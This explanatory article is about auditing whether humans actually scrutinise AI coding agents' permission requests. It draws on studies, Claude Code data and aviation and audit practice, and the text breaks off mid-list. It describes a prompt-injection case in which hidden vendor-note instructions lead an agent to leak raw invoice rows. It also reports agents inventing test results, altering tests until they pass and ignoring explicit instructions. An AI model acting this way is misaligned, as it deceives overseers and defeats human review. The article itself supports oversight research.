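# Direct observation and session review of humans approving AI agent actions

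## Why a record of approvals does not show whether anyone looked

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of these actions can do harm, so many agents ask a person for permission before taking them. The agent's message asking for permission is an approval request, and the person who answers it is the reviewer.

Software usually records reviewers' answers, but a click on "approve" looks the same in the record whether the reviewer studied the action or never read it. Direct observation and session review are attempts to find out which happened. Somebody watches reviewers at work, live or on a screen recording, and notes what they do before they answer. Aviation, hospitals and financial auditing have long experience with audits of this kind.

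### The request and the log

Suppose a coding agent is setting up a project and asks a programmer for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, a shell command that runs the file setup.py. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this as an example of an uninformative request, because the command looks routine but approving it authorises any code in the script. The file might install a few libraries, delete a folder or send passwords to a stranger, and the request would look the same in each case. A reviewer would have to open the file to find out what it does.

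In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the reviewer can approve an action once, approve it and tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind, refuse it, or close the request without answering. On most requests, the reviewer can also attach a note to the answer.

An interaction log automatically records requests, answers, times, clicks and opened files, but not images of the screen. Claude Code can export one, and Anthropic documents its fields. Each permission decision produces an entry with the time, the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and a code for where the decision came from. The code distinguishes a one-time approval from a lasting one, and a refusal from a dismissal. It also marks decisions that a stored rule or setting made without asking anyone, so a long list of "accept" entries may include many actions that no person saw. The log omits the command's text unless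 someone turns on detailed logging. Another option, off by default, adds how long the action waited for a decision. No field shows whether the reviewer read the command or opened setup.py.

Waiting time is weak evidence that a reviewer read a request, even though it looks like the best clue in the log. The log shows the same twenty seconds whether the reviewer spent them reading or answering a text message. Even reading the request may not help if it leaves out what matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. In their leading example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to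 the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

Participants who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Another group saw the user's original restriction, the history of the file and a sentence stating the combined effect. They took 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2%. A third group saw the same facts as a plain list in chronological order. They took the longest, at 38.6 seconds, and approved 32.5%. The difference between the two fuller screens could be chance, but the slowest group did not refuse the most unsafe requests. People who saw the conventional prompt may have made a sincere effort, but the decisive fact was not on their screen. Their effort could therefore hardly amount to scrutiny, meaning an examination that would probably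 have led them to refuse a harmful action.

### Anthropic's figures

According to Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many people approve individual requests by reflex.

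The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether anyone looked. If two requests in a hundred deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 98, only two fewer than someone who approves all 100 without looking. The comparison with plans is more informative, but some plan rejections are ordinary editing, which is much less common with shell commands because they give people less to edit. The button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change.

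The experiment is better evidence, because everyone in it faced a request that deserved a refusal. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the check let through.

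The testers were not working on their own code, so the dangerous command threatened nothing they owned, and they had some reason to hurry through a paid session. A developer with a year of work on the disk might well look harder. Anthropic was also arguing for a product, and its announcement cites the result to justify moving approvals from people to the automated check. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, but testers who reached a fiftieth request may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic also does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

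Even so, the testers rejected very few of the dangerous commands. If developers on their own projects rejected three times as many, they would still approve more than half. Anthropic's data from real work is weaker evidence of the same problem. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and the people who chose the automated check may have differed in other ways.

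The experiment does not show why so many testers approved. Some may never have read the command, and others may have read it and failed to see the danger. A log would contain the same entry in both cases, although inattention and a command that people cannot understand need different remedies.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers evidence that people refuse requests when they can judge the action described. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Each request described its action in plain language. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task and refused the rest. Of these participants, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved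 a public post saying that the user was travelling. People who clicked without reading would have approved both at about the same rate.

These participants also had nothing of their own at stake, so low stakes cannot fully explain Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan had asked them beforehand how they felt about such actions, which may have made them more alert. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. That is half the 16-second median that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent on the conventional prompt. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but an analyst who took the longer time as a sign of greater care would have been wrong here.

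### What developers report about themselves

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Of these 105 developers, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor predictor of how someone handles approval requests. This may be partly because code stays on the screen to be inspected, while an approval request requires a prediction in the middle of other work. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, reported closer review of four types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets.

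Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

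The 61% is the share for "at least one" of seven action types. The shares for single types were much lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or outside tools. Wu and colleagues also point out that skipping a close look can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions.

All of this is also self-reported. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, until the requests began to look alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% reported paying close attention to permissions,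 so the share of attentive reviewers seems to depend a good deal on how the question is asked. Salerno and colleagues list the lack of direct observation and interaction logs as a limitation of their interviews. Often there may be no logs, since only 41 of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit agent actions.

### The approvals still left to people

Fewer requests now reach a person. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of active Claude Code command-line users had written rules that let certain shell commands run without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. On August 14, the company began to make auto mode the default. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions in place of the user and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's current documentation lists auto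 mode as the built-in default for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

Some decisions in Claude Code still go to a person:

- actions for which the user or the organisation has written a rule that says "ask", for example before every upload to a shared code repository
- tools whose makers have marked them as needing a person's answer
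- commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory (in the terminal this request expires after two minutes, and the agent then gets a refusal)
- the agent's first attempt to read a file outside its working folders
- actions that come up after the classifier has blocked three in a row, or twenty in one session
- plans, when the agent works in the mode where it must propose before it edits
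- most edits, shell commands and network access in Manual mode, which some users choose and which remains the default for organisations under Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law

The approvals worth auditing are those that still reach a person. Several are requested because the action is hard to undo, or because someone decided in advance that a person should look. When a request follows repeated blocks, the reviewer may be about to overrule the classifier that screens the agent's actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. Earlier tests that Anthropic described support this recommendation, because the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. An audit of reviewers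 would not find such misses, because an action that the classifier passes never produces a request.

It is also unclear whether the experiment with 1,053 testers applies when requests are rare. A reviewer who sees two a day may behave differently from one who has just answered fifty. The closest figure, the 17% from early in the sessions, is not reassuring.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations plant harmful-looking requests among the real ones and count how many their reviewers catch. Finding out what reviewers do with the real requests requires watching them. In shadowing, an observer sits with the reviewer or follows the screen in real time. The log records only "accept", but the observer could note that the reviewer opened setup.py first, or was on the phone while the request waited. With a session recording, which is a video or replay of the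 screen, an observer can rewatch the seconds before the click as often as necessary and match them to the log entry. An observation form is a fixed list of defined behaviours that every observer fills in the same way. It turns live or recorded observations into counts that an organisation can compare across reviewers and with the log.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied developers working with coding agents. The researchers sorted the activity in each recorded session into fourteen types, with reviewing the agent's output separate from merely monitoring it, and counted approvals and rejections as events. They measured how long developers viewed code but inferred nothing more from it, because a recording alone cannot show why someone has the code on the screen.

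## What counts as scrutinizing an action

An observer can note that a reviewer opened a file or that a request stayed on the screen for twenty seconds, but whether either counts as scrutiny depends on the definition. A reviewer scrutinises an action if they examine it in a way that would probably have led them to refuse it had it been harmful or wrong, where "wrong" covers anything the user did not want.

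The definition does not depend on whether the reviewer approves or refuses. A careful reviewer approves most requests because most are harmless, and a careless one can refuse every request without examining any. People can also look at a command without taking it in. Time spent is a poor measure of scrutiny, as Hossain and colleagues' slowest group showed. Accuracy is weak evidence when harmful requests are rare, because a person who approves everything is then nearly always right. The definition includes the word "probably" because even a careful reviewer can miss a well-hidden danger.

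### Information, comparison and dependence

Suppose an agent asks to run `rm -rf build`, which deletes the folder called build without asking for confirmation. To scrutinize this request, the reviewer first has to find out relevant facts, such as what the folder contains and whether another copy exists. The reviewer then has to compare these facts with the purpose of the action, which might be to clear away files that the computer can easily generate again. Finally, the reviewer's decision has to depend on that comparison, so that they would have refused if the folder had held handwritten code.

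A review can fail at any of these points. One reviewer may never check the folder and so lack the information. Another may check it but have forgotten what the agent was supposed to clean up, which leaves nothing to compare the contents with. A third might notice the handwritten code but approve anyway, because a deadline is close or a refusal needs a manager's consent. The code is lost in all three cases.

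When the comparison is inconclusive, a reviewer has still scrutinised the action if they refuse it or ask the agent for more information, but not if they approve it. Refusing or asking would have kept a harmful action from getting through.

Whether the reviewer's answer depends on the comparison is a matter of what the reviewer would have done in other circumstances, so no single approval can prove that the reviewer would have refused something worse. In the same way, a smoke alarm's silence in a kitchen without smoke does not show that the alarm works, because an alarm with a dead battery would be silent too.

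A calculation with invented numbers shows how little approvals reveal about whether a reviewer is careful. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful. Half of a company's reviewers are careless and approve everything, while the careful half approve every harmless request and refuse nine out of ten harmful ones. A reviewer picked at random has a 50% chance of being careful. Careful reviewers approve 99.1% of all requests and careless ones 100%, so that chance falls to 49.8% after one approval and to 29% after a hundred in a row. Approvals alone can only lower it. A single refusal would prove that the reviewer is careful, but only because the careless reviewers in this example never refuse anything, even by accident.

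A person's disposition to scrutinise requests also covers only some kinds of harm. A programmer who would catch any attempt to delete files may miss a command that sends them to a stranger. Someone who would refuse to send a report to an unknown address may still approve sending one like Hossain and colleagues' report.csv, which was going to an approved recipient. A claim that someone scrutinises requests is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which harms that person would catch.

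### Quick experts and slow readers

A decision made within two seconds can be full scrutiny. Suppose an experienced programmer immediately refuses a request to force-push to the main branch, which can overwrite a team's shared code history. The command contains the relevant information, the programmer knows that nothing in the task calls for it, and they would have answered differently if the command had been harmless. A correct approval in two seconds can also qualify, for instance when the agent asks to run a test command that the programmer wrote an hour earlier.

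Whether a programmer scrutinized a command depends on whether they would have noticed a changed word. Someone who has approved the same command forty times may recognise it without reading it, and an observer would see the same two-second approval whether or not they had read it. Anthropic tested for this weakness in an experiment with swapped commands.

A newcomer might spend a minute on the force-push request, reading every word and looking up the options, without asking whether the task calls for a force-push. The newcomer has studied the command but not compared it with anything, and would have approved it for any other task.

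Thorough reading can also fail when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge the code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, one of whom had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said, after admitting to being no judge of Go. An observer would have recorded an exemplary review. An experienced programmer can follow much of the logic in an unfamiliar language, so the reading probably caught some kinds of mistakes, but few that only a Go programmer would recognise. Another interviewee described approving code that used unfamiliar libraries without being able to judge it, saying, "I usually will have to trust the model."

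### Checks borrowed from elsewhere

Some reviewers read only the agent's summary. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees skims the agent's explanations and its closing list of changes to check that it "did the right thing based on what it said". A reviewer who does this is judging the agent's work against the agent's own account of the task, and so can miss a mistake in how the agent understood it.

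*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggests that such summaries are often unreliable when something has gone wrong. The study collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among these 207 cases, where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, gave a false account (such as invented test results) in 11%, and acknowledged the harm in 21%. People chose which failures to report, so the sample provides little evidence of how often summaries are wrong in ordinary work. But whether a reviewer scrutinized an action depends on what they would have done had it been harmful, and in most of these cases the agent's account would have given them no warning.

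Those accounts came after the damage, whereas a reviewer reads the agent's description before the action. That description can be just as misleading if the agent has misunderstood its own command. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell expands an unquoted tilde to that directory's path. If the agent had sincerely summarized the command beforehand, it would have mentioned only deleting a stray file.

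Passing tests are better evidence than a summary, because a test can fail. Several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees relied on tests, and one explained that bad test results are easier to spot than bad code. Another thought that developers could stop reading the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. That condition is hard to meet. The study of file misuse includes agents that changed the tests until they passed instead of fixing the faulty program. Even unaltered tests mostly check whether a program does what it should, and may not detect that it also copies the user's passwords. A reviewer who relies on tests has scrutinised the action only for faults that would have made the tests fail. If an agent asks to delete something, a test run after the deletion is too late to prevent it.

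Other developers ask a second model. One interviewee gives two agents the same prompt and has more confidence in the result if they agree. In a Reddit discussion analysed in *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a developer described having Claude write a plan and Codex criticise it until the two agreed. A second model helps if it has information the first one lacked or tends to make different mistakes. If both see only `python3 setup.py` and neither opens the script, their agreement means little. It means even less if the second model already knows the first one's answer, a problem that also arises when nurses double-check each other's doses.

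A person who simply passes on a model's verdict is not scrutinising the action, although the person and the model together may be. The combination may be safer than an unaided reviewer, since Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did. In that case, an audit should credit the protection to the model, because the organisation might otherwise count the person as a second safeguard.

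### Requests that do not show their effects

Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of file misuse. Some commands are too long to follow. For example, one user wanted to replace one word in one file, and Codex requested permission for a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the agent can access.

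Some short commands are harder to check than `python3 setup.py`, where the reviewer can at least open the script. For example, `cargo build`, which programmers use every day to build software in Rust, also runs scripts from libraries written by strangers. A malicious library's script could read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. A reviewer who had read every line of the project's own code would still miss it.

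Nobody can follow every command to the end of such a chain, and the definition does not require it. How far a reviewer has to look depends on where harm is likely. If the reviewer wrote setup.py yesterday and the agent has not touched it since, a glance at the file name may be enough, but the reviewer needs to read a script that the agent has just downloaded. When reading is impractical, the reviewer can refuse, or have the agent run the command in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files the command can reach but does not protect the files inside it.

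Another remedy is to show people an action's effects instead of an opaque command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user sees a list of the files that the agent has added, altered, renamed or deleted. A reviewer who wanted a new web page has an obvious reason to object if the list includes the file that controls who may log in to the computer. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed on the list, where a user could still reject them.

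YoloFS gives the reviewer information that the command did not contain, but the reviewer still has to compare that information with the task. People could learn to accept lists of changes as automatically as they accept commands. Some requests also have to come before the action, because reading a password, for example, cannot be undone. For these, YoloFS shows the file's path and requests permission for the agent to read it.

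### Oversight before and after the request

Developers do much of their checking at other times. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight:

- **Control before the task.** Developers write standing instructions and settings. One keeps a list of things that the agent must never delete, while another uses the defaults and has barely looked at the configuration.
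- **Planning with the agent.** They draft and correct a plan together, and split the work into pieces small enough to check.
- **Monitoring during the run.** This was rare, and most interviewees never set out to read the agent's reasoning.
- **Review afterwards.** Interviewees talked about this the most. One reads and approves every line of code meant for serious use, while another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

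An observer who watches only the moment of approval can underestimate how carefully a reviewer checked an action. A developer who has just spent half an hour agreeing with the agent on the design of a new database table may need only a second to recognise the request to create it, because most of the checking happened during the planning.

The same observer could also rely too much on the plan. A plan describes what the action should do, but the reviewer still needs to know what the particular command will do. Five of the 17 interviewees treated the plan as an accurate account of the agent's work, and one of them said, "I don't care what it does in between." In the study of file misuse, the model's action departed from what the user intended in 130 of the 290 reports, and in 56 the model failed to follow explicit instructions. Someone who approved actions based only on the plan would not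 have caught these departures.

Later review can make up for a quick approval if the action is reversible. A developer who approves an edit without checking it, then reads the changed lines before sharing them, has postponed the check, which may be a sensible use of time. Later review cannot undo a password leak or restore a deleted folder that has no backup. Of the file misuse reports where recoverability could be judged, 40% described losses that the user could not fully repair.

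The interviews have limits as evidence. They show only what developers say they do, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewer asked what people did before, during and after a run, which is partly why the answers fall into those periods. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw so little need to monitor the agents.

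Park and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. They watched 19 developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to diagram how they worked. The developers distinguished between monitoring the agent, waiting for it, and reviewing the finished work. One said of the waiting, "I do something else—other work, or I just watch YouTube." Another reads the agent's output for a while, turns to other things and comes back. If a request arrives while the reviewer is doing something else, they have to recall the task before they can compare the request with it. To judge the reviewer's answer, an observer needs to have seen the planning and has to stay until the developer accepts or rejects the result.

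### How financial auditors test a review

Financial auditors have the same difficulty with signatures. Companies rely on what auditors call management review controls, in which a knowledgeable person checks figures or estimates for errors. A finance director might compare each department's spending with its budget every month and sign the sheet. The auditor has to find out whether this review would catch a serious error, which the signature alone can't show.

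In October 2013, the staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, issued guidance on the problem. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a policy organisation for the profession, summarised it for audit firms in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*. According to the summary, confirming that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control works. Auditors should look for evidence of the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate significant differences, and of the reviewer's conclusions. Asking management whether the review took place is not enough on its own.

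The guidance also names features that make a review precise enough to catch errors. One is the criterion for investigation, such as a rule that the director must look into any department more than 5% over budget. Another is how predictable the expected figure is, because a reviewer with only a vague expectation will not notice a moderate error. Someone reviewing an agent's actions likewise needs a clear idea of what the command should do and a rule for how far it can depart from that before they refuse it.

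Auditors also may not conclude that a control works merely because their other tests found no errors in the accounts. They have to test the control directly. The same reasoning applies to the silent smoke alarm and to a company whose agents have not yet caused an accident. The 2013 summary attributes this rule to Auditing Standard No. 5. By 2020, the standard with that title was numbered AS 2201.

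*Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) is based on 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight interviews with the companies' auditors. Fogarty and colleagues write that initials on a document show that a reviewer saw it, but not how good the review was. Many auditors had responded by demanding ever more paperwork about each judgement, and the companies saw little benefit. They recommend more observation and questioning. An auditor who attends the meeting where managers discuss an estimate may learn far more than one who collects the slides and calendar invitations.

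Companies that pay for the paperwork have an interest in this conclusion, and a foundation linked to financial executives helped commission the study. The argument is still plausible for approval requests. If an organisation made reviewers type a reason for every approval, it would soon have thousands of sentences such as "looks fine". A financial review can take hours and leave notes and queries, whereas a reviewer who approves a command in five seconds leaves almost nothing for an auditor to inspect.

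### What the law asks of a human reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as originally adopted, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In guidelines from 2018, the European data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and it has to come from someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

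These conditions correspond closely to the parts of scrutiny. The data provide the information, competence lets the reviewer make the comparison, and authority lets the answer depend on that comparison. But a reviewer can meet all the formal conditions and still approve by habit, so an organisation that wants to know whether its reviews are meaningful has to look at how people carry them out. If it does this by watching employees, the laws on monitoring workers also apply.

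Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, covers only systems classed as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists as high-risk software that sorts job applications, systems that decide who gets a loan, and safety components in critical infrastructure. A coding agent that asks to run a script will usually fall outside these categories. An agent that screens applicants and asks a recruiter to confirm each rejection could fall within them, and its decisions could also come under data protection law.

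*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces), interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

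Most of Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. A provider could meet the design requirements with a clear screen and a working stop button, even if the overseer approved everything. The article comes closest to requiring scrutiny of each case in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is deemed disproportionate by law.

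None of these duties applies yet. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms both dates and gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Systems already on the market by these dates will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

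## Shadowing reviewers with a structured observation form

Shadowing is the live observation of reviewers during ordinary work. It can show what reviewers actually do, whereas the EU's oversight rules mostly concern what they are able to do. For each approval request, the observer uses the form to record details such as whether the reviewer opened the file the agent wanted to run.

In shadowing, the observer records dull approvals as well as reckless ones, so the organisation can work out how often reviewers approve a script without opening it. A manager who informally watches a programmer for ten minutes will probably remember one reckless approval and forget thirty dull ones, and a colleague might remember something else.

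Shadowing also differs from a performance evaluation, in which an examiner judges one person and the result can affect their job. Airlines evaluate pilots in "line checks" on ordinary flights. Pilots usually follow procedures closely during these checks, according to *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. An examiner therefore rarely sees the shortcuts that pilots take on other days.

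Shadowing is meant to teach observers about the work, including the parts that no individual controls. The FAA gives the example of a spoken call that pilots must make before landing. If 5% of crews get it wrong, those crews may have a problem, but if 50% do, the procedure probably needs changing. Similarly, if half of a company's reviewers approve one kind of request without opening the file, the company should look at the design of the request before retraining anyone.

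### The origin of the cockpit audit

The best-documented model for this kind of observation is the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which trained observers ride in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, on regularly scheduled flights. It grew out of a question from managers at Delta Air Lines in 1994 about whether pilots on ordinary flights communicated, divided up work and checked each other's actions, as they were taught in the course Delta had developed in crew resource management. The managers already had results from simulator sessions and line checks. But many of them thought these results showed how well pilots could fly and revealed little about how crews worked together, according to *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003), an account by the audit's developers.

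Delta worked with researchers at the University of Texas, who had begun developing the method in 1991 with FAA funding. Within three months, a team from the airline and the university observed more than 450 flights. They described each phase in writing and rated behaviours such as leadership and cross-checking. Other airlines followed. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, later published a manual for such audits, *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002). According to the manual, the early audits showed that crews worked quite differently from how a typical training department pictured it. A company that teaches its reviewers to open every script before approving it has the same reason to observe whether they do.

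In 1996, the researchers and Continental Airlines widened the audit to cover threats and errors. A threat is a difficulty from outside the crew, such as a thunderstorm or a late runway change. An error is something the crew does, or fails to do, that departs from what the crew or the airline intended. For each error, the observer notes who made it, who noticed it, how the crew responded and what resulted. At one airline described in ICAO's manual, 85% of errors had no consequences, so they would never have appeared in accident reports.

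### How observers carry out the audit

Management and the pilots' association each list acceptable observers, and the airline invites those on both lists. Most are ordinary pilots from the same airline, because an examiner in the jump seat would make the flight feel like a test. The company that the developers founded to run these audits usually adds two or three retired pilots who have observed at other airlines. The FAA recommends such outsiders because they notice hazards the airline's own staff no longer see. At Continental, observers who were not pilots had to land the aircraft in a simulator before auditing a flight, according to Flight Safety Digest's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005). An observer of approval requests would likewise need to understand shell commands, and might come from a neighbouring team.

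In the developers' five-day training, observers spend two days in a classroom learning the method and the form, two days making their first observations, and a final day comparing results and correcting misunderstandings. The FAA's guidance, which the FAA still lists as active, allows two to three days, and Continental's course took two. Both then bring observers back after a flight or two to discuss what they recorded, which makes these programmes more similar to the five-day version. The FAA also recommends practice on scripted scenarios or videos. If a trainee's account of a trial flight lacks the detail needed to reconstruct what happened, the trainer discards it and sends the trainee out again.

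On the day of the flight, the observer asks the crew for permission, and the airline promises not to use the observation to discipline anyone. The observer makes only brief notes in a pocket notebook, because filling in a form in the cockpit would distract the pilots. If the crew asks afterwards how they did, the observer politely declines to say. The observer interrupts only when the flight seems to be in serious and immediate danger.

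An observer shadowing reviewers needs a similar rule for when a reviewer is about to approve deleting a customer database. The observer should speak up, then record what the reviewer had done up to that point. Otherwise the record would show a refusal that the observer caused as the reviewer's own decision.

After the flight, the observer fills in the form and writes a detailed narrative, which often takes three to four hours. ICAO's manual includes a completed example for a flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles. The captain was in a hurry, and the first officer, who had a month's experience on the aircraft, forgot to set the markers on the airspeed indicator for take-off. The first officer also skipped the checklist item that should have caught this, and noticed the mistake only as the aircraft accelerated down the runway. The observer recorded two procedural errors and gave the crew's cross-checking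 the lowest of four ratings. An accurate record that the crew had run the checklist would not have shown the skipped item.

During the climb, the same crew failed several times to verify altitude changes with each other, and the observer classed this as deliberate because of the repetition. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports a talk in which James Klinect, one of the audit's developers, defended this kind of inference. He said that observers cannot know what a pilot is thinking and have to rely on visible signs, such as repetition or an open remark about ignoring a procedure.

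By then, his organisation had collected more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. Crews with poor or marginal ratings for monitoring and cross-checking were twice as likely to mismanage errors. This suggests that observers were rating something that matters for safety. However, the same observer rated the crew and recorded its errors, so the errors may have lowered the rating.

Next, an analyst compares the codes on each form with the narrative and corrects any that do not match. Three to five people from different parts of the airline then meet to check the data against the airline's manuals. The FAA says none of them should have been an observer. If an observer recorded an error because a pilot omitted a spoken call that the airline's procedures do not require, for example, the group deletes that error. Klinect and colleagues add that these meetings make it harder for managers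 to dismiss unwelcome results.

In an audit of approvals, a group with the power to delete recorded errors might remove one recorded against a reviewer who didn't open a file, if the request already displayed the whole change. The group could also delete errors because they are embarrassing, which is a good reason to include the reviewers' representatives and to keep a list of every deletion.

### What changed at Continental

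Continental used its 1996 audit as a baseline. It then trained every pilot in managing errors, made other changes throughout the organisation and repeated the audit in 2000. Klinect and colleagues quote a Continental manager, Captain Don Gunther, who reported a 70% reduction in non-conforming approaches, which are landing approaches that fail the criteria for a stable descent, such as the right speed and flight path.

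This comparison shows that the observed flights improved, but not why. Continental changed several things at once, and other conditions may have changed over the four years. Airlines also tend to choose their worst results as targets, and an unusually bad figure often improves at the next measurement even if nothing is done about it. The observers may have been more lenient in 2000, or the pilots may have been more careful while being watched.

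Flight data can rule out some of these explanations. ICAO's manual describes an unnamed airline, probably Continental, where the share of approaches that failed the criteria fell from 34.2% in 1996 to 13.1% in 1998, even though the later audit applied stricter criteria. Data from the airline's flight-recording programme showed a similar decline. The recordings do not depend on an observer's judgement, so lenient observers are unlikely to explain the improvement. To show whether the training caused it, the airline would have needed a comparison group, such as pilots who took the course a year later.

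Checklist use improved less evenly. *LOSA Data and Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Gunther, 2003), a set of slides about the 2000 audit of 385 flight segments, reports a significant drop in "protocol" checklist errors but no change in unintentional ones. The protocol errors were apparently deliberate departures from procedure, such as running a checklist from memory.

If crews follow checklists more closely, the FAA says, the airline should ask whether they also detect more errors or whether the improvement is "simply cosmetic". The results at the airline in ICAO's manual were encouraging, since its crews caught 15% of their own errors in 1996 and 55% in 1998. Similarly, if a company orders its reviewers to open every changed file, the share of files opened might rise from 30% to 90% without making anyone more likely to refuse a harmful change. Seeded tests, in which the company plants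 harmful-looking requests among the real ones, could show whether refusals had risen too.

Observation would still be needed alongside seeded tests. Continental's 2000 audit found that crews handled some minor malfunctions well in the simulator but badly on real flights. In the air, a fault seemed to startle the crew, and all the pilots worked on it without the checklist while nobody flew the aircraft. A reviewer who does well in a training exercise might similarly do worse when a request interrupts other work.

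### Two kinds of double check

Cockpit audits cover a whole flight, but observers can also focus on a single check. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital in Sydney. For most medicines, hospital policy required a second nurse to check the dose independently, which meant the nurses were not to tell each other details that might influence the check, such as the drug's name or the calculated dose.

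Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications trained for eight weeks and then shadowed nurses on nine wards. They recorded each dose on a handheld device and sorted the checks into four kinds:

- **independent**, when the two nurses completed every step that the observer could see without sharing information
- **primed**, when one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check
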